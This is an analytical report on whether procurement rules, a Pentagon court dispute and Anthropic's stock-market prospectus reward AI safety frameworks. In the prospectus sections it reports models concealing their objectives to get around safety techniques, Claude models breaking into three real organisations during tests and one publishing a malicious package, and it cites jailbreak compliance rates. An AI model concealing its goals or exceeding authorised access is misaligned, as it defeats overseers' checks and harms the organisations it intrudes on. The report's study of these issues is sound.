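The difference in wording explains much of the split. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic changes how Claude works by training it not to do certain things, and that this counts as manipulating the product whether or not the supplier means any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not aim at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

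The two courts looked at essentially the same events, so wording cannot explain why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority's account has some support, since Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any trouble from the Pentagon, and Hegseth acted only when the company refused the clause. But Judge Lin's account better fits two facts that the clause alone does not explain. The Pentagon banned all commercial dealings, which went far beyond replacing a supplier, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic the day after the formal determination.

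Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of wide importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

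Going into December 2026, each side had won under a different law. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but it could not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and other federal agencies could buy Claude. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, though the Pentagon had already asked some to certify that they did not use it.

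### How far the case bears on safety frameworks

The Pentagon's hostility to the two limits is poor evidence of how buyers feel about safety frameworks. A usage restriction stops the buyer from doing something it may want to do, while a promise to test a model before release at worst delays the buyer's access. Trump and Hegseth both complained about Anthropic's terms of service in their posts, and neither mentioned the RSP or the tests behind it. The Pentagon was also the most powerful buyer in the world and in the middle of a political quarrel, so a bank or hospital would be unlikely to behave the same way.

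The D.C. Circuit's reasoning bears more directly on safety frameworks than the dispute itself did, because frameworks also lead developers to build refusals into their products. In the majority's terms, a supplier whose model will not explain how to culture a pathogen has stopped it from performing a task. The same argument could apply if the Pentagon wanted that explanation for lawful research into defences. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

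A small episode from 2025 shows how this could happen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency works on dangerous diseases, so the refusals may well have come from the kind of protections against biological weapons that the RSP calls for. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still repeatedly brought up the refusals.

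The risk to other developers is probably modest for now. The majority doubted that Claude would be dependable partly because the contract dispute was unresolved, so a developer that gets its safeguards into an agreed contract should be in a better position than Anthropic was. But developers can no longer assume that the government will see built-in safeguards as an advantage.

### What the dispute cost

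The agreement was worth at most $100m a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's run rate at the time. Hegseth's boycott was the bigger threat, because a company that sold parts to the army and used Claude to write software for its shops would have had to give up one or the other. Anthropic told Judge Lin that if the full measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the estimate, but Anthropic produced it to win an injunction and so had good reason to assume the worst case.

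The measures applied in full for only four weeks. In that time the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut Anthropic off. One business partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it, and investors raised similar worries. The order does not give the number of these customers that then paused or cancelled a purchase.

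Accounts differ on what became of Anthropic's government contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, while the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The injunction may account for some of the difference. Any losses were too small to show in the company's totals, since its run rate more than tripled between February and May. Anthropic still told investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases regardless of how the litigation ends (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

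It is much harder to show that the refusal won Anthropic any business. The government's lawyers argued that the company had not suffered, because its valuation had risen since February. Judge Lin replied that her injunction had protected it. Both explanations could be true even if no customer chose Claude because Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. Some customers probably did, but Anthropic's rapid growth makes it hard to tell how many, just as it makes it hard to detect any reaction to the RSP rewrite.

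The refusal may have been a stronger signal than a published policy, because turning down the Pentagon would be a very expensive way to fake having principles. Corporate customers who wondered after the RSP rewrite whether Anthropic would keep any commitment under pressure got some evidence that it would keep these two, but they learned little about its testing for biological weapons.

Other developers could conclude from the dispute that insisting on such limits is commercially risky. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue over limits attached to an agreement worth at most $100m a year, while OpenAI gained a Pentagon contract. A company that cared only about sales would have signed. The designation also gives suppliers a reason to leave such limits out of their terms, since it showed that the Pentagon may do more than take its business elsewhere.

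The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which had to replace a model that Hegseth himself had praised. Trade associations told the court that their members would have to rebuild products they sold to the department. The Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's technology, however. In April, Anthropic offered government agencies access to Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos within weeks of the designation.

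## What civilian government purchasing rules ask for

The Pentagon negotiated terms with Anthropic individually, but civilian agencies buy AI under general, public rules. We can therefore check whether and where those rules help a supplier with a safety framework win contracts. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies how to buy. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared contracts that many agencies use and writes the standard clauses for them.

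### Risk depends on the agency's use

OMB issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and insurance. An agency that uses a model to decide who gets a benefit, for example, must follow a set of minimum practices and stop using the model if it cannot reduce the risks enough.

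These duties fall on the agency and depend on how it uses the model, whereas a safety framework's trigger levels depend on what the model could do, whoever uses it. An agency that uses a model only to summarise public comments could therefore treat it as low-impact, even if the developer has rated it Critical for cyberattacks. FS-ISAC's questionnaire for banks also depends on how the model is used.

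The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchasing. Agencies must test the products on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable, and their contracts must let them keep testing afterwards. When they test independently, they must use their own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The supplier must give them the access and time they need. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then watch closely and get detailed results.

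Testing a model on questions its supplier has never seen is, on paper, a much tougher check than a questionnaire, because the supplier cannot prepare the model for them. But the tests are meant to show whether the product suits the agency's task. OMB's suggested scoring criteria mostly reward features that reduce dependence on one supplier, such as standard software connections, open-source licences and public prices without exclusive discounts. A developer that delayed a model for six months to finish its safeguards would get no credit for doing so under these criteria.

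Neither memorandum covers AI used in national security systems.

### The documents a supplier must hand over

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB put it into practice in December with a third memorandum, M-26-04. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies may buy a language model only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral. They must ask every supplier for four things:

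- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides and other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

The safety framework is not on the list. Agencies must collect the developer's rules for its customers, but not the developer's rules for itself.

The system card partly makes up for this, since developers use it to report how a model did in tests for dangerous abilities. A purchasing officer could learn from one whether a new model came close to a trigger level for biological weapons, but the officer's job under M-26-04 is to find out whether the model is biased. OMB says in a footnote that an agency may also use these documents to compare suppliers more broadly, if it says so when it invites offers. A framework could therefore count in a federal purchase, but only if the agency chose to consider it.

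Agencies that want more information can ask which outputs the safety filters block and how the supplier tested for bias. They can also ask about any change made to comply with the rules of "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, that covers safeguards added to satisfy California or the European Union, so developers might have to explain those safeguards to federal buyers.

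OMB also tells agencies to make the neutrality requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum sets no such penalty for a supplier that skips the tests in its own safety framework. Even the neutrality checks may be weak. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

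### Whether suppliers may keep their own limits

GSA published a draft contract clause for AI on March 6, 2026, a week after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require suppliers to grant the government a licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) described the clause as turning the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor.

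This draft could have applied to the safeguards in a safety framework as well as the limits in a usage policy. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could stay. But Anthropic relies mainly on filters outside the model to keep its promises about chemical and biological weapons, and those would have had no such protection. If GSA had treated the filters as a discretionary policy, Anthropic might have had to switch them off for government users who wanted a lawful answer. A developer could have replied that California's law obliges it to follow its published framework, but the clause was designed to override the developer's terms.

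GSA may not have intended this, because the same draft required suppliers to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails".

Suppliers objected mostly to other terms, such as GSA's ownership of custom work, a ban on foreign components, and a rule making contractors responsible for AI companies they had no direct dealings with. The revised draft of June 17 narrowed the proposed licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed this change but still asked for a clearer scope and a phased start.

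GSA issued the final version of the clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The clause still overrides a supplier's policies and commercial terms wherever they conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Whether a supplier can keep a limit on use therefore depends on what the clause requires. For example, a ban on mass surveillance conflicts with a right to use a model for any lawful purpose, but not with a rule on where to store government data. Suppliers can probably keep more of their limits than under the March draft, though an agency that wants fewer limits could still press for that in its own contract, as the Pentagon did.

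Three parts of the final clause could help an official who cares about safety. GSA may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Suppliers must still tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens safety guardrails.

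That duty to report is the closest these rules come to penalizing backsliding on safety, but it covers changes to the model, not to the developer's safety policy. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 would not have triggered it, because the safeguards on existing models stayed in place. If Anthropic had loosened a filter on a model that agencies were using, it probably would have had to tell them.

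A contractor that builds its product on another company's model has to make "best efforts" to vet that company. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor can document this vetting with signed statements from the subcontractor and existing audit or certification material. Corporate purchasing departments already file largely the same documents.

The public argument over the clause was about data and ideology. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced its detailed neutrality rules with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved and said the change showed how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier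 Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological". GSA relaxed its terms in response to objections over two rounds of comments. Suppliers and campaigners can evidently influence government purchasing terms, but nobody quoted in these accounts was trying to get safety frameworks included.

### The low-price agreements of 2025

GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in August 2025, before most of these rules existed. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quotes Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of the catalogue, saying GSA was focused on models that prioritise "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". He did not mention dangerous abilities or the developers' policies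 on them.

AI developers then offered agencies their products for almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year, Google charged 47 cents, and in September Elon Musk's xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents over 18 months. At these prices, agencies could not pay a premium for a careful supplier. The developers were in effect buying a position with a very large customer, hoping officials would get used to their products before paying full price. OMB had warned against that kind of dependence in April, but its new contract rules applied only to purchases opened from September 30, 2025, after all four offers had been made.

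xAI is the best test of whether safety records mattered. In July 2025 Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. Wired reported the next month that GSA had dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts, and later that an internal email had told staff to put Grok back in the catalogue at the White House's request. The agreement went ahead in September.

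The safety framework made no visible difference to xAI's admission. xAI had published its final version in August, a month before the agreement, so all four developers had a framework by then and having one did not set any of them apart. Grok's posts were also not the sort of harm that a framework covers. They were much easier to judge than a hidden flaw in bioweapons testing, since anyone could read them, and they failed the government's own test of neutrality about as clearly as a model can. If Wired's account is right, the failure delayed xAI's admission by a couple of months at most, which is too small a loss to deter a careless seller.

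Wired reported that GSA's first reaction was to drop the supplier, which suggests that officials did care. A private company's chief executive can also overrule its purchasing department, but few companies are as open to political pressure as a government agency, and Musk had recently been a senior adviser to the president.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's purchasing guidelines, first issued in 2024 and separate from the state's law on safety frameworks, require a supplier to disclose any generative AI in its offer and describe the system on a standard form. The department that wants to buy the system assesses the risk of its own planned use. A stricter safety framework gives the supplier no advantage.

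In March 2025, the European Commission's network of public buyers updated a set of model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Their use is voluntary. The fuller version, for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep technical documentation, and accept audits. A ministry buying software to sort job applications could use this version to demand evidence about discrimination. Like the American memoranda, the clauses cover a particular system in a particular use.

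The other document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, which can check it as their regulator, not as a buyer. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A European ministry can still buy from either, and would have to add its own condition if it wanted to favour suppliers that had signed.

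The two systems could also conflict. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that suppliers to GSA must disclose whether they have modified or configured a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. A supplier might have to disclose a filter that a developer added because of the EU's rules.

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. Neither is legally binding or a contract to buy anything. They describe how the companies might help with public services, and commit the companies to working with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Safety therefore features more prominently than in GSA's price agreements, but as cooperation on research and testing rather than a standard the company has to meet before a department can use its product.

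| Rule or agreement | Must the supplier have a safety framework? | Does it count in choosing a supplier? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | No | Only if the agency says so in advance | Nobody; agencies test whether the product suits the task |
| GSA's clause | No | No | Nobody, though the government may test the model for safety |
| 2025 price agreements | Not among GSA's stated aims | No sign that it did | No sign that anyone did |
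| California's purchasing guidelines | No, though a separate law requires large developers to publish one | No | Nobody; the department assesses its own use |
| EU model clauses | No | No | Nobody; the buyer may audit the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signs the safety chapter | Not by itself | The AI Office |
| UK memoranda | No | No | Nobody as a buyer; the AI Security Institute tests models separately |

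### Could governments check claims better than companies can?

In principle, governments could test models far better than corporate buyers can. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ specialists and have tested models before release under agreements with developers. They can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that banks don't have. They can also run the same test on several developers' models, which would show a buyer which developer is ahead.

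Cost is another reason. Suppose a thorough test costs $2m and is worth $20,000 to each of 200 agencies (invented figures). No agency would pay for it alone, but together they would get $4m of value from it. The same reasoning applies to private companies, but they would first have to set up a common fund, while a government already has an institute to do the work.

CAISI showed what this might look like in September 2025, when it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A purchasing officer can understand that result without training in AI. But the administration already regarded Chinese models as a threat, and the study did not rank the American suppliers that agencies were choosing between.

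The purchasing rules make little use of this expertise. In its three memoranda, OMB leaves product testing to the agency that wants to buy the product, and does not require a good result from an institute before a sale. The clause gives the government a right to test for safety, but a department that buys a chatbot to answer letters has little reason to spend money finding out whether it could help design a virus.

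Testing the product an agency has bought would also miss a lot. In its March draft, GSA described assessments of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with its safeguards switched on. Such a test can show that a filter stops obvious requests. Testers need a version with the filters off, and often several weeks, to find out how dangerous the underlying model is and so whether the developer chose the right trigger level. Neither test would show whether the developer had protected the model's weights from theft or used the model internally before finishing its own checks.

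Developers have mostly given the institutes that deeper access voluntarily, and they would have a reason to share less if a bad result could lose them government sales. The obvious remedy is to make access a condition of selling to the government. That threat would be credible only if the government were willing to do without a good model for a while. It was willing to do without Claude over limits on how the military could use it. After a public failure by Grok, however, the White House reportedly wanted that model back as soon as possible.

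## Anthropic's prospectus and stock-market listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which gave investors a chance to judge its safety claims. It published its prospectus, the Form S-1 filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, on October 26 and amended it in November. Its shares started trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to word it carefully.

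Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million.

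### Safety as a business asset

Anthropic tells investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy systems, which is Amodei's usual argument. It also warns that losing its "safety-focused positioning" could drive away enterprise customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company", and mentions the guardrails and trusted access programmes it uses to block misuse.

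The warning about customers supports the race-to-the-top argument, since it means Anthropic's management thinks a worse safety reputation could lose it business. But "positioning" means how customers see a company compared with its rivals. Both careful testing and good publicity can protect it, though the publicity may stop working if someone finds out that the testing was poor.

Investors also can't tell from the warning how likely the loss is. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Leaving a risk out is usually more dangerous for the company than including it, because shareholders who lose money may claim that the company hid it. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence that management expects it to happen.

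Customer spending is better evidence. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 30, 2026. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier, counting anyone who has left as paying nothing. So the customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were spending roughly nine times as much a year later, after the RSP rewrite, the Pentagon's designation and the 30-day data rule. Some may still have left because of one of these. For example, if one of ten customers paying $1m each had quit and the other nine had each increased their spending to $10m, retention would still be 900%.

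Anthropic also describes winning corporate customers through individual users, which bypasses the people who might ask about its safety framework. Its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, calls these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they use Claude on their own and then push for it at work. Surveys by Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz had both found signs of this, and the prospectus shows that Anthropic counts on it.

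A few very large buyers could have more influence. Two corporate customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic. If either required evidence of careful testing before signing its next contract, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse. SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, however, and would have to be ready to answer the same questions about its own testing.

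### What safety costs

Anthropic also tells investors that its safety work can delay releases and that the returns on it are uncertain. Delays matter because revenue can depend heavily on new models. According to the prospectus, models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of revenue in one quarter. That share of the $11.56 billion in revenue from the second quarter of 2026 would be over $9.2 billion.

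If Anthropic held a model back for three months, most customers would keep paying for the older one. Anthropic would lose only the revenue from customers who moved to a competitor's better model and the new business the delayed model would have attracted. If those came to a tenth of the $9.2 billion (an invented share), the delay would cost about $0.9 billion in a quarter.

The third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer's models fall behind. Revenue grew 45%, to $16.8 billion, after growing about 145% in the second quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, thinks Anthropic struggled because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the data retention problems with Fable, which Anthropic discusses in the prospectus, and claims by others that demand is seasonal. If a few months of weaker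 models can slow growth this much, a deliberate pause could too.

Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% in response to the third-quarter figures. That is $80 billion at the $2 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking. He says the fall was small only because people already knew that Anthropic had had a difficult few months. Listed companies have to report their revenue every quarter, so shareholders would see the effect of a pause within a few months. While Anthropic was private, it could have explained a pause to a small number of investors beforehand.

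The company's bills would not stop during a pause either. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that it cannot cancel. Other estimates are higher, and Mowshowitz's own total for computing is roughly $800 billion. One agreement, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

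These commitments are less of an obstacle to a pause than they look. At the end of June Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the Journal's figure for two to three years if the payments were spread evenly. The payments are uneven and the early years will probably cost more, but Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months. It could also use the idle computers to serve customers on its existing models, though it is less clear whether its customers would wait.

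### A business plan that leads towards a trigger level

Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means using its AI to build better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A company that closes the loop could well end up with the kind of model covered by the RSP's remaining promises to delay. So Anthropic is telling investors that its success depends on an ability that its safety policy treats as a reason for extra caution.

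These two documents are consistent, because the RSP commits Anthropic to delay only when it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful too. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on how fast to develop AI, and international cooperation. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. This could reassure an investor who worried that Anthropic might give up revenue for safety.

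Evaluators inside the company could still matter. Someone who works alongside the staff may notice skipped tests or a convenient result, so problems are more likely to be exposed. A careless developer also has more to lose than a careful one by letting evaluators in, so by Spence's test, letting them in is a better signal than the RSP itself. The strength of that signal depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

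### The risks that Anthropic disclosed

Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, by CBS News's count. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports its acknowledgement that this concern exists "within our organization". Several of the other warnings concern things that a safety framework has to get right:

- **Testing before release.** Anthropic says it may not discover some abilities until after it has released a model, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.
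- **Measurement.** Its models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".
- **Time.** New models could arrive so quickly that Anthropic does not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them.
- **The company's own tools.** Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing part of its research, including research on safety, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work that is meant to catch it.

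An investor who believed these warnings would trust the RSP less, because its trigger levels work only if Anthropic can tell when a model has reached them. Anthropic warns that this may become harder.

Anthropic also says in the prospectus that AI's freedom to act can lead to unintended results, and Hindustan Times reports that it gives recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Anadolu Agency had reported on these in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Three models, one of which Anthropic used only internally, had broken into real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident.

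Public exposure of incidents like these is supposed to hurt a careless seller's business, but it's hard to see that effect in the figures. Revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, but none of the reasons Mowshowitz lists for the slowdown involves the break-ins. Some customers may have given Anthropic credit for disclosing them. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative for customers who wanted a more careful supplier, had just had a worse incident at Hugging Face.

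Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers therefore have a limited interest in preventing a catastrophe at Anthropic, as they do at companies that sell AI agents.

Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", since the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. They were making different comparisons, as the prospectus is alarming next to those of other companies but mild next to what Anthropic's own staff say. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science,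 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that the risk from current models was low.

### A policy that the company can revise

In the weeks before the listing, the current version of the RSP was 3.4, the fifth that Anthropic had issued that year. On its website, Anthropic says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where "iterative" means that the company expects to keep changing its approach.

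Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on policies like the RSP, so a listing gives them no say over the next version. Before buying, an investor had to decide whether to value the RSP as a promise about the future or as a description of what Anthropic was doing at the time. Treating it as a description is safer, because Anthropic had already removed its most demanding promise.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an angry critique, calls the original pledge to pause the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. It points out that Anthropic dropped the pledge, raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed the first paperwork for its listing, and only then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to keep building. The order of events is suggestive, but Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping the pledge, and its growth in those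 months would have attracted investors anyway. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down also counts against the critique, because it came two months before the listing, when a company that cared only about its share price would have kept quiet.

### Who could hold Anthropic back

Anthropic's charter divides its shares into several classes with different powers. Mowshowitz sets them out in his newsletter:

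| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Ordinary matters |
| N | Holders including Google, Amazon and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, until the holder sells it and it becomes Class A |
| F | The founders, through a single share | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of directors who together form a majority of the board |
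| E | Employees, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new Class A shares the company issues. If public shareholders proposed that Anthropic restore its old promise to pause, and all voted for it, the founders could still defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders' voting power also protects them when they want to be careful. If they held a model back for six months and the share price fell by a third, other shareholders could not outvote them. Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic and sell it much of its computing, so they might prefer faster growth, but their Class N shares carry no vote. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns, which gives the founders some defence for a decision that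 loses money. The structure therefore leaves restraint up to the founders, and whether it is better than an ordinary company's depends on how far one trusts them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be the check on them. Directors it elects make up most of the board, and a board can normally block a decision or replace a chief executive. The RSP also gives the trust a say over some Risk Reports. But Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left, and the trust to take over then. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

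The employees may therefore cast the deciding vote if the founders and the trust disagree about a dangerous model. Their votes depend on what they have pledged to charity, which favours people who care about more than their own pay. But a pledge's value depends on the share price, so employees who want to fund good causes have a reason to dislike a pause. Some are clearly worried about what the company is building. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its safety teams, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", and that commercial pressure is one reason they continue. Nobody can know how such people would vote on their own company's launch.

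### What investors asked about

The clearest request from an investor came on October 15, eleven days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, wrote to Amodei urging him to postpone the listing until Anthropic had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quotes his argument that prudence should apply to the timing of a listing as well as to the pace of AI.

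The city had little bargaining power. Its funds had about $7 million of their roughly $330 billion, or about 0.002%, exposed to Anthropic through private equity. They also could not credibly threaten not to invest, because they track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares that Anthropic was set to join after listing. A spokesperson said the funds would then "automatically become long-term investors". Such a fund buys the shares whatever it thinks of the safety policy, cannot sell them without departing from the index, and cannot outvote the founders.

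But funds like these, which buy shares automatically, have more financial reason than other investors to want restraint, because they own a small piece of almost every listed company. Suppose a fund has 1% of its money in Anthropic and 99% in other companies, and an attack assisted by Anthropic's AI halves Anthropic's value and cuts the value of the rest by 2%. The fund loses 0.5% of its money on Anthropic and nearly 2% on everything else, so about four-fifths of its loss comes from the other companies. An investor who owned only Anthropic shares would ignore those other losses.

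Levine's letter is unusual in treating safety as something investors must assess. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that Anthropic had told prospective investors at a meeting that same week how fast its third-quarter revenue had grown. After the prospectus came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis was most struck by how little of its money Anthropic had spent. David Hsu of the Wharton business school did raise the danger with CBS News, calling it "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

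Professional analysts also looked at governance, but mainly to find out who would control the company. PitchBook (2026), which publishes data and research on private companies, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance in a note in June, before the prospectus was public. It expected the final score to be between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The analysts wanted to know whether Anthropic had completed its conversion to a new structure, whether Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would have founder control, and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. The range allowed for a fall of 2.5 points but a rise of only 0.5, which suggests that they saw more to lose than to gain from the answers.

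These questions matter for safety because the answers determine who could stop a release. But PitchBook asked them for potential investors, who usually count founder control as a drawback because it stops shareholders from removing bad managers. Changing the RSP would not affect any of the three answers. PitchBook was more explicit about computing, saying that unless Anthropic presented a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029, the company would get a lower score and investors would keep demanding a discount for the risk.

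### Why the share price does not settle the question

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range it had announced, according to press reports. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives the same price. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, about 34% higher. The rise suggests that the 93 pages of risk factors did not frighten investors, but it doesn't show that they ignored the safety policy or approved of it.

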